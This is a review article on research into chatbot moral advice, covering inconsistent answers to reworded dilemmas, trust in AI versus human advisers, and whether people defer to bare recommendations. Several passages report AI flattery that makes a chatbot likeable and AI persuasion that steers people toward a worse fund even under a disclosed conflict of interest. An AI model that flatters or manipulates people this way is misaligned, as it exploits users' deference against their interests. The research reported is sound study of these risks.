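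The 2026 tests still find these defects, which are worst in small models. That gives some reason to expect the strongest current systems to be steadier, although only two of the eight models in the table were commercial, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and both are old. Many of these tests also require a one-word answer, while people who ask a chatbot for advice usually get several paragraphs. A longer reply could mention both sides and do less harm than a bare "no".

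Consistency is also a limited measure of quality, since a model that always advised people to break their promises would be perfectly consistent. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some biases serve people well. Reluctance to intervene, for example, may be sensible in an adviser who has heard only one side of a story. It is much harder to defend a model that advises a patient to go ahead with an operation because it is already scheduled, when it would have advised the same patient against scheduling it.

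### Do models know what matters?

Optimists point first to how much a model has read. In Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, says that a person can learn from only so many books and experiences, whereas "an LLM basically knows the Internet". He adds that LLMs reason about morality far better than the average person. A chatbot also has no personal stake in the problem and will go over it ten times without getting tired. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists similar hopes, that such advisers would be detached, impartial and free from human prejudice.

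Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser of this kind in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* in 2018, before chatbots were common. It would be better informed than any human expert and would always give the same advice when the user's moral criteria and the relevant facts were the same. Chatbots now come close to being that well informed, but the rewording experiments show that many have given different advice when the same question was worded differently.

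The best evidence that the advice is good concerns its breadth. MoReBench is a set of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a philosopher-written checklist of what a good analysis should include. Leading models' answers had covered only about 60–75% of the checklists, which looked like a poor result. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written essays, which can't mention everything. When they had models write checklists too, GPT-5.4's covered 88% of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89%.

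The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers' lists lacked. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the philosophers, 11 models had 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers. Most of the extra points, though, were about how to reason or present the advice, such as separating facts from assumptions. The models and philosophers had about the same number of unique points on consequences and harms.

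Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score for models' essays rose from 71% to 89%. Their complaint may well be right, but it would be more convincing if people had rewritten the criteria, since the essays being graded were also written by AI models.

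A model can identify the considerations that bear on a decision and still give advice that depends on how someone asks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, nearly as many as GPT-5.4, but it is also the model that chose inaction both times in 49% of the scenarios about the deer and similar cases. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it.

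Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, writing in Nature in 2026, distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to testing for competence is what they call the facsimile problem. A model that gives a good answer to a famous dilemma may have reasoned its way there or may have reproduced an answer from its training data.

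Philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors recommend testing models on unfamiliar dilemmas and varying the details, an approach May discusses in a UAB Reporter article (2026). A lie to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a model's advice should depend on that detail but not on whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The same questions should also appear in several formats, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

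*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) develops one such test, which checks whether a model picks out the same morally relevant features after changes that shouldn't matter. This avoids having another LLM judge whether each answer is correct, which would assume that the judge has the ability being tested. But the test measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same important fact every time could still do well.

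May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might. The laptop seller may not care, as long as the advice is good. People have written so much about broken promises that a model could give good advice about them by imitation alone. Imitation is less dependable when a dilemma is unusual, or when the person asking leaves out a detail without realizing it matters.

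## Do people trust AI moral advice when they know what it is?

Most people say they trust moral advice from an AI less than advice from a person, even when the advice is identical, so quality can't explain the difference. But the gap looks fairly small once people have read the advice, and how much they say they distrust AI poorly predicts whether its advice will sway them.

### The same advice under a different label

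Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human's judgment over an equally good machine's. Psychologists first studied it with statistical predictions, where people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray extended the idea to morality in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They found that people object to machines making such decisions in areas like transport, parole and healthcare, apparently because machines seem to have no inner experience. But people might be more comfortable with a machine that only gives advice, because they still make the decision themselves.

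*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of moral advice with 2,604 people in the UK. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis plans in advance. In the first study, 1,008 participants read dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In one of them, a man hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill the whole group. Participants gave their own view, then read an adviser's recommendation with a one-sentence reason. The researchers told half of them that the advisers were human experts and the other half that they were AI systems, but gave both halves the same recommendations and reasons.

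Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers and were less willing to trust them on other issues. They also put more blame on anyone who followed an AI's advice. A second study, with 1,030 people, had the same results. The effects on trust were small to moderate by psychologists' usual standards (standardized coefficients of 0.12 and 0.29). Participants still tended to rate the AI advisers above the midpoint of the trust scale, so their lower trust in AI didn't generally mean they thought it untrustworthy.

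Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree with that adviser again. Those who agreed with an AI were less likely to expect this, as if they thought its good advice was a fluke.

### What people expect an AI to recommend

Myers and Everett also varied the recommendation. Some advisers gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the best overall result for everyone affected, so they recommended smothering the baby. Others said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less than the other advisers when the killing was the means of saving people, as with the baby, but more when the death was a side effect, as in diverting poisonous gas from six patients toward one soldier.

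Participants' agreement with the advice explained part of this. About 70% of participants favored the utilitarian option in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% in the others. After the researchers adjusted for agreement, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study included utilitarian advice that didn't involve killing anyone. In one dilemma, Janet has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is housebound and lonely after an operation. The utilitarian adviser tells Janet to build the houses. Two thirds of participants favored the person closer to home in dilemmas like this one, and they trusted the utilitarian adviser less. But the difference in trust was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for participants' agreement with the advice.

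Utilitarian advice reduced trust in both human and AI advisers, and the studies don't support the claim that it reduced trust in AI more. In the one test where the loss of trust clearly differed, which covered killing as a means and adjusted for agreement, human advisers lost *more* trust than AI ones. The University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, adds "especially when it's utilitarian" to its headline, which could give readers the impression that AI advisers lose more.

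People expect different moral advice from an AI than from a human. In the last study, 377 participants saw how four unlabelled advisers handled three versions of a dilemma about killing one colleague to save the rest. One adviser always recommended the killing and another never did. A third changed its answer when the number of lives at stake rose from five to about a thousand, and a fourth changed its answer only when the person deciding was a woman instead of a man. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one that always recommended killing, about twice the share expected by chance. Participants most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, and they also picked it most often as the human.

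People may therefore be wary partly because of the advice they expect an AI to give. That expectation may be wrong, since the GPT-3.5 models in the moral Turing test by Garcia and colleagues were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

Participants least trusted the fourth adviser, which changed its answer for an irrelevant reason. Many language models have the same fault, as the experiments with reworded dilemmas showed. But someone who asks a chatbot a question only once sees one answer, so they can't notice the inconsistency.

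All of these advisers were fictional, and participants saw only a short description and a sentence or two of reasoning. An actual chatbot's answer gives people much more to judge.

### Before and after reading the advice

Meincke and colleagues took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's Ethicist column and used two full-length answers to each, one by Appiah and one by GPT-4. All of the dilemmas appeared after GPT-4's release, so Appiah's answers were unlikely to be in its training data.

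In a pilot study, the researchers hid the sources of the answers from 187 participants: 100 people online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Those who rated answers one at a time found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who compared the two answers to a dilemma chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online participants chose it 60% of the time, the panel 56% and the students 51%, but only the online participants' preference was clearly different from an even split. Only 11 panel members made these comparisons, so the pilot is weak evidence about what experts in general prefer.

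The main experiment involved 642 people, each of whom considered five of the dilemmas.

| Participants | What they saw | What they were choosing | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | The dilemma only | Whose advice they would prefer to receive | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| 211 | The dilemma and both answers, with sources | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.2% | 46.8% |
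| 212 | The dilemma and both answers, without sources | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues point out that the two groups were asked different questions as well as given different information. The first group chose between advisers, while the second chose between answers. Someone could want a person's advice on a troubled marriage and still think ChatGPT's answer was more useful. Knowledge at Wharton gives the natural reading of the fall from 72.6% to 53.2%, which is that people warm to AI advice when they see how good it is. But some of the fall may reflect the change in question, and we can't tell from the experiment how much.

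The last two groups can be compared directly because they read the same answers and responded to the same question. Showing the sources raised the share who chose Appiah's answer from 46.3% to 53.2%. Participants who saw the sources also rated his advice as more useful than the AI's, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. There was no clear difference in the ratings when the sources were hidden.

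The paper's abstract misleadingly describes the 46.3% as what remained of algorithm aversion. Those participants didn't know which answer came from a machine, so they couldn't have rejected it for that reason, and they may simply have liked Appiah's answer better. The seven-point difference is the better measure of aversion. It is much smaller than one would expect from the 72.6% figure, although it was enough to turn a slight majority for the AI into a slight majority for the columnist.

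In four of the dilemmas, participants who had read the AI's answer chose the AI less often than those who chose before reading it. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move unattended gear on a beach. In these cases, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterward, so it still needs to be tested separately.

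### Who trusts AI more?

In a July 2026 Washington Post article, *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, psychologist David DeSteno reports that the more religious people were, the more likely they were to see chatbots as having moral authority, and the more often they sought moral guidance from them. This may be surprising, since religious people can already turn to clergy and scripture. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for how much moral advice people seek in general.

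DeSteno's collaborators Helen Zheng and Liane Young led the research. The article appears to be based on *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, a preprint by Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026). In two preregistered studies with 695 Americans in total, both religious belief and religious engagement predicted greater openness to asking AI for moral advice.

DeSteno suggests that religious people consult chatbots more because they see them as authorities, but consulting a chatbot often could also lead people to see it as an authority. DeSteno also says that the reasons for the pattern remain unclear. Douglas Yeung, a behavioral scientist at the research organization RAND, offers one possible explanation. The magazine Relevant quotes him as saying that religion has always involved trust in forces beyond human understanding. He adds that clergy, religious texts and communities used to mediate that trust,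 and a chatbot user can bypass all three.

People may be open to asking AI for advice without viewing AI favorably. *God or the Machine?* used surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans to study how religiosity relates to anxiety about AI and to seeing it as a threat. It examined an aversion to "playing God" as one possible explanation. A believer could object to building AI for that reason and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother.

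People's impressions of a particular chatbot may also matter. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a survey of 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot about dilemmas relevant to young adults. Those who saw the chatbot as more independent, likeable or intelligent also saw it as more capable of telling right from wrong. The link with likeability is a little worrying because a chatbot can make itself likeable by flattering people. But this too is a correlation, and the participants received no advice.

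### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

People might trust AI less than a person and still give its advice just as much weight. Psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) describes the method and results in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). When first asked, most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a person than from an AI. Participants then decided how much to put into investments, knowing that they could win or lose real money. Each got a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount.

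In all three experiments, AI advice moved participants about as much as human advice did, although most had said they would rather have a human adviser. In the one experiment that also measured trust, participants who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they were just as responsive to the AI's recommendations.

The result doesn't seem to depend on a single choice. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) described two investment experiments of this kind: 138 people played 32 rounds in one, and another 578 played 26 rounds in the other.

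These decisions were financial, not moral, which could matter because people generally accept algorithms more readily for tasks that seem to be about data than for moral questions. An investor might accept a machine's view of a fund but object to it judging right and wrong. Musso and Kappes also didn't test whether the AI's recommendations were any good, so we can't tell from their results whether participants *should* have given the recommendations less weight.

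Results vary even in finance. A study of 3,600 Americans by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi found that people responded less to stock market forecasts when AI was involved (University of Auckland, *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, 2024). Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts than others did.

In contrast, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that AI had more influence than people did. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it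 as a bank's and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice, even though such a conflict of interest is a better reason for suspicion than a general dislike of AI.

The format may explain some of this variation. A forecast gives people little more than a number and a source, so those who doubt the source have little reason to change their minds, whereas a chatbot can make a case and answer objections. This is only a guess, because no experiment here compared the two formats directly.

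*Dissociated Responses to AI*, by Aydin and Malle, reports two studies in which an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's, although they approved of the AI less and trusted it less. Aydin and Malle suggest that people can be influenced by an AI they distrust because they assess the content of advice separately from its source. The laptop seller might find the chatbot's point about the uncle's trust convincing and still rate the chatbot itself poorly. Landes and colleagues found a similar pattern with everyday moral dilemmas, where participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found them no more persuasive.

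Trust can also be high when influence is low. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the LLM as more trustworthy than the human advisers, but it didn't change donations. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by psychology researcher Scott-Sharoni, one of them on moral judgments. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less they changed their answers, even though participants rated humanlike AI more highly.

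### Why wary answers to surveys aren't reassuring

Surveys often find that people are wary of AI advice. For example, *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) reports on a study of more than 2,100 US investors in which trust in AI-only advice had fallen and demand for human guidance had grown. A similar survey result about morality would suggest that most people will treat a chatbot's moral advice with caution.

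But these surveys ask about AI advice in general, as Meincke and colleagues did with their first group. Respondents can judge only the source, so their answers depend heavily on their opinion of AI. That opinion may matter much less when they read advice about their own problem and can also consider its arguments. Many surveys also ask people to choose between a human expert and an AI, but someone deciding late at night whether to confess something to a spouse may have no expert to call. Their only alternative to the chatbot may be no advice at all.

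Antipov reports that, according to Kappes, concern about AI is growing in Britain and the United States even as more people use it for help with study, work and their private lives. Younger people use AI more than older people do but view it more negatively.

If trust in AI moral advice fell from one year to the next, then, its influence might not have fallen at all.

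## Are people moved by the reasons or by the bare recommendation?

The bare recommendation seems to matter more. In two experiments, people followed a chatbot's moral advice about as readily when researchers removed the reasons as when they left them in. People did resist advice that came with absurd reasons, so they weren't following blindly. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, some other results conflict with these, and people may treat human advice similarly.

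### Following whichever answer they saw

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment that used ChatGPT's answers as moral advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a fresh conversation each time and changing only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind for the experiment.

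Each participant read one answer and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

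The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. When ChatGPT recommended pushing, 63% of participants approved, compared with 25% when it recommended against. Among participants who believed the same words came from a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The gap in approval between the two recommendations was therefore 38 percentage points under ChatGPT's name and 55 under the moral adviser's. The researchers call the two effects almost the same, but the difference between them only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so ChatGPT may have had somewhat less influence. There was no sign of this in the switch version.

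Afterward, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. That figure alone doesn't prove they were mistaken, since a 38-point difference is possible if the advice changed only about a fifth of judgments in each group. Better evidence that they were mistaken comes from the judgments they said they would have made without advice. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, people who had read a case for the sacrifice tended to say they would have favored it anyway, and people who had read a case against it tended to say they would have opposed it. Only 67% thought other participants would have judged the same without advice.

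These results cover 767 of the 1,851 participants. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who couldn't correctly say who had given the advice and what it was. That makes sense in a test of labels, but people may be more likely to remember advice that impressed them, so the advice could have a smaller effect on casual readers.

### Recommendations from a dubious source

ChatGPT's answers in that experiment all came with arguments. The same researchers had tested recommendations without arguments before ChatGPT existed. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) asked people to imagine choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter thinks the stranger is the better candidate for a job but feels an obligation to the friend. An adviser tells the recruiter whether favoring the friend is ethically acceptable but gives no reasons. The other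 scenarios were about which of two firms to raid and who should get a place on a kidney waiting list.

The researchers varied what participants knew about the adviser. The table shows how many of the 1,593 people who passed a comprehension check leaned toward the friend.

| Adviser | Told that favoring the friend was acceptable | Told that it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| An impartial person | 43% | 23% |
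| An algorithm that imitates impartial people | 34% | 20% |
| An algorithm that works in an unknown way | 32% | 21% |
| An algorithm that imitates convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |
| A convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

Participants ignored the human criminal, but the algorithm trained on criminals' judgments influenced them about as much as the impartial person did. They may have assumed that nobody would build such an algorithm unless it worked, or they may have paid little attention to where its judgments came from. The comparison between the criminal and the algorithm is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested the algorithm first and the human criminal later instead of assigning people to the two at random.

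Here too, about three quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but more than half thought most other participants would have judged differently.

### Taking the reasons away

Landes and colleagues ran three studies to find out what makes AI moral advice persuasive. If people defer to an adviser because it seems reliable, they should follow a bad adviser less. If the reasons persuade them, they should follow advice less when it contains no reasons.

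In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, with GPT-4o's case for either the selfish or the generous option. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed the same advice came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point slider, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The adviser's name made no detectable difference to this effect. But the study was small, and the margin of error on that comparison was about 11 points, so it can't rule out a substantial difference.

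Study 2 tested whether an adviser's past performance matters. The researchers asked 490 people to help test a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first judged a dilemma, then asked AdviceAI about other problems. The researchers had told it to give some participants useful advice and the rest advice that only looked useful. When one participant in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then read a sensible case for one side of the original dilemma, supposedly from AdviceAI, and judged the dilemma again.

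Participants could see that the second version's advice was bad, rating it −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the good version. But selfish advice then moved both groups about 18 points toward the selfish option. Generous advice moved people 6 points the other way when it came from the good adviser and 11 when it came from the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance.

People may have judged AdviceAI by its latest answer. After reading the sensible advice at the end, participants who had seen the bad version raised their rating of its quality from −33 to about 1. The study suggests that people didn't discount sensible-looking advice because of AdviceAI's bad record, but it doesn't show why the advice persuaded them. They might have found its reasons convincing or trusted it because it looked sensible.

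Study 3 tested these two explanations against each other. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and got selfish advice at the end. One group read the same kind of reasons as before. Another read a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money without reasons, plus a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the advice equally long. The last group read that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels also favored the sale.

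The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. Adding good reasons made no detectable difference to people's answers, although those who read them thought the advice better supported, and were more likely to say it had made them rethink, than those who read none. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, toward keeping the promise. The researchers hadn't predicted this and say it should be interpreted cautiously.

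Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it "seems good enough". Readers look for obvious signs that something is wrong and, if they find none, give weight to the recommendation. Many people similarly check that a chatbot's computer code looks reasonable before they try it. Readers who check moral advice this way would notice the squirrels, but they could easily miss an important omission in a polished case for breaking a promise. Landes and colleagues think moral questions deserve more care, though philosophers disagree about when deferring on such questions is a mistake.

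### How much did people defer?

The effect in Study 3 was modest. Before the advice, participants who went on to read good reasons or none averaged about 25 on a slider that ran from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Afterward they averaged about 17, which still favored the generous option. If the selfish end of the slider counts as the adviser's position, the weight they gave the advice was

$$\frac{17 - 25}{-50 - 25} \approx 0.11$$

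so they moved about a ninth of the way. The average hides a lot of variation, though. In Study 2, selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27. Since these changes ignore direction and can't be negative, such a wide spread suggests that some people changed their minds a great deal while many barely moved.

Study 3 could also have missed a small benefit from good reasons. Going by its averages, advice with reasons moved people about 10 points, and advice without them about 7. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to give them a good chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points in people's final answers. The advice therefore seems to have kept most of its influence without the reasons, but the study doesn't show that the reasons added nothing.

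### The trolley problem without an argument

A larger experiment, run in May 2023, provides stronger evidence that arguments add little. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) again used the bridge version of the trolley problem. The researchers took two of ChatGPT's old answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against, and made a second version of each by keeping only the recommendation. As before, some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT and others thought it came from a moral adviser. The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants in the analysis who said that pushing the stranger was right.

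| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

ChatGPT's advice made a difference of 43 points with an argument and 54 points without one. A gap of 11 points could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that arguments are counterproductive, but it does make it unlikely that ChatGPT's argument added more than a few points to its influence.

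The results for the moral adviser were similar, with a difference of 57 points with the argument and 59 without it. So the tendency to follow a bare recommendation may have little to do with AI. The ease of getting a recommendation may be new, since a chatbot will supply one at any hour on almost any subject.

These effects are much larger than the 7 to 10 points that people moved in the laptop study, perhaps partly because of when the advice came. Landes and colleagues asked participants for a judgment before advising them, so people had an answer to stick to. In the trolley experiment, people read the advice first. That experiment also had no group without advice, but most people disapprove of pushing the stranger when nobody advises them, so the recommendation to push probably accounts for most of the difference.

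### Do people justify the choice afterward?

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice helps people escape a painful choice. Both options in the bridge dilemma are terrible, and a recommendation spares people from working out which is worse. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, says more cautiously that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape". People who escape this way then look for something that makes their decision seem reasonable.

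After making their judgments, participants rated the adviser's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice on scales from 0 to 6. Among those who had followed advice with an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than people who thought it came from a moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19). But they rated the advice itself as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the words were identical. The pattern was the same for advice without an argument. On the researchers' account, people who had followed ChatGPT couldn't tell themselves that they had listened to an authority, as those who had followed a moral adviser could, so they told themselves that the advice made sense.

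A simpler explanation is that people may need to find advice more plausible before they will follow a source they don't respect. These ratings came only from people who followed the advice, so they may have judged it plausible before they followed it. Krügel and colleagues reject this explanation because they assigned the advisers at random. But random assignment makes the full groups comparable, and the people who chose to follow the advice may still have differed between the groups.

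The paper's other argument is better. Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, and they gave ChatGPT less authority than the moral adviser. If plausibility or authority made people follow advice, then advice with an argument and advice from the moral adviser should have influenced their judgments more, but neither clearly did. This shows that people's opinions of the advice poorly explain its influence, but it doesn't show that they formed those opinions to justify themselves.

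The escape explanation also doesn't easily account for how participants treated the convicted criminal's advice. Following it would have let them escape the recruiter's choice between a friend and a stranger, but they ignored it, so people don't seem to accept just any escape.

### Is it really deference?

Someone can respond to a bare recommendation without deferring to it. The reason to prefer $300 to $200 is obvious, so a participant who reads "sell the laptop for more money" might think again about what an extra $100 would buy and change their mind for a reason of their own. In Study 3, this would look the same as deference. A better test would use a dilemma in which most people overlook the most important reason, as with the friend who points out that a mountain bike is wrong for a flat, paved road. If people followed the advice just as much without being given that reason, it would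 be much harder to say that they had worked it out for themselves.

The arguments may also have been too weak to add much. Krügel and colleagues describe the arguments in their first trolley experiment as "well-phrased but not particularly deep", and they reused two of them in the later one. The laptop advice mainly made the obvious point that an extra $100 would be useful. A weak argument might not make a recommendation more persuasive, even to readers who think carefully about arguments.

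Study 3 tested only selfish advice, and people might need more convincing to give up $100 than to take it. Someone who already wants the extra $100 may just be looking for permission, which a bare recommendation provides. The study also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would set the same low standard for a friend or a philosopher. The trolley experiment suggests they might, but it tested only one unusual dilemma.

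The experiments also used old models. The trolley experiments used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, and by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the later one, ChatGPT reliably recognized the dilemma and no longer took a side. The laptop studies used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Newer models may give better reasons, and Landes and colleagues think longer conversations may be more persuasive. But if people mostly respond to the recommendation, it also matters that a developer's update can change what a model recommends. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

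At least one study found that reasons make a difference. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations without an explanation influenced moral judgments less than the other kinds of influence it tested, while recommendations with reasoning had about as much influence as social pressure from people. Participants' comments in interviews suggested that they had used the AI's moral principles in their own thinking. The interviews are weak evidence, because people in the other experiments were bad at judging how advice affected them, but the difference in influence is evidence against the idea that reasons never matter.

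*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) gives mixed evidence. Its four studies covered sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem as well as everyday ones, and found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort, which fits the "good enough" account. But in the first study, advice against sacrificing someone was influential while utilitarian advice had little effect, so people weren't accepting every sensible-looking recommendation. The weak effect of utilitarian advice also conflicts with the trolley experiments, where a recommendation to push the stranger had a large effect.

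In Wolff's last study, people were more likely to reverse an earlier decision if they found the advice helpful. They may have weighed the advice carefully, or they may have called it helpful because they had changed their minds after reading it. The same ambiguity makes the plausibility ratings in the trolley experiment hard to interpret.

### Older adults and difficult choices

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's arguments could reverse a judgment people had already made. In Japan, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite one. After reading the counterargument aloud, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version.

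Older participants reversed more often in the switch version (39%, against 23% of the students), but the difference between the age groups wasn't statistically clear across the two versions. The evidence was stronger that older people moved further along the answer scale in the switch version. In the bridge version, older people who reversed had scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. Age may not be the cause of any of this, because 84% of the students had used an LLM before, compared with 12% of the older group, and a chatbot that argues back may seem more impressive to someone who has never seen one.

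Participants' general trust in AI didn't predict whether they would reverse their judgment. In both versions, those who had found the choice difficult were more likely to reverse. This fits the suggestion that advice offers relief from a hard decision, but one would also expect it if they had weighed both sides and found them nearly equal, because one new consideration could then reasonably change their judgment.

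Tamura and colleagues say that their participants may have been checking only whether the counterargument seemed good enough. The results are compatible with that account but don't test it, because everyone got a full set of arguments rather than a bare recommendation. The study also had no human adviser for comparison. Participants could also have felt pressure to change their answer after an experimenter reminded them of it and they saw an AI disagree.

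### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

People do seem to care about reasons when they choose whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the choice was between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the advisers' replies went like this:

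| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the person's decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend |
| Shared only the decision | Go to the party | Going demonstrates your competence and helps your reputation |
| Shared only the reasons | Stay home and prepare | You can care for a friend better over time if you don't overextend yourself |

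Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar problem. In 40% of cases they chose the one that shared only their reasons, in 31% the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and in 29% the one that shared only their decision.

This seems to contradict the finding that a recommendation works as well without reasons. But Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not whether any adviser changed their minds. People in Study 3 also thought more highly of advice with good reasons, but the reasons made no detectable difference to how much they changed their minds.

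The 40% is also weaker evidence of a preference for shared reasons than it appears. When two advisers both recommended the participant's supposed decision, the one that also shared their reasons was barely more popular (31% against 29%). And the researchers inferred that decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking what the participant would do. Someone who cares a great deal about friends might still want to stay home and prepare, in which case the adviser that "disagreed" with them was recommending what they already wanted.

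The preference faded when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. They could also refuse all help with these tasks, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult but 38% of choices about which adviser could act for them. People seem much warier of letting an AI act on a decision than of letting it recommend one, although a recommendation they barely examine could lead to the same action.

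## Does the advice change what people believe and do?

It can, but a lot depends on what the AI is trying to do. People sometimes think a chatbot's advice is excellent and then decide as they would have anyway. But when researchers instruct an AI to persuade, it changes opinions more than champion debaters do and raises more money than professional fundraisers. Most experiments in the previous section used imaginary dilemmas. Those in this section mostly involve real money, participants' own problems or their political opinions, though several measured only what people said they had done or would do.

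### Good reviews, same donations

In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, which involved 572 people including the human advisers, participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 far above the human advisers, by 0.98 standard deviations for rationality, 0.92 for trustworthiness and 0.91 for how convincing the advice was. Participants also said ChatGPT-5.5 had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had. Yet the people it advised gave no more of the £97 to charity than those who had a human adviser or no adviser.

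Many participants doubted that their human adviser was human, but donations still didn't differ when the researchers left those people out.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Going by the published statistics, LLM advice could plausibly have led people to give anything from about £10 less to £1 more than they would have with no advice. So the LLM may have made people somewhat less generous, but it is unlikely to have made them much more generous.

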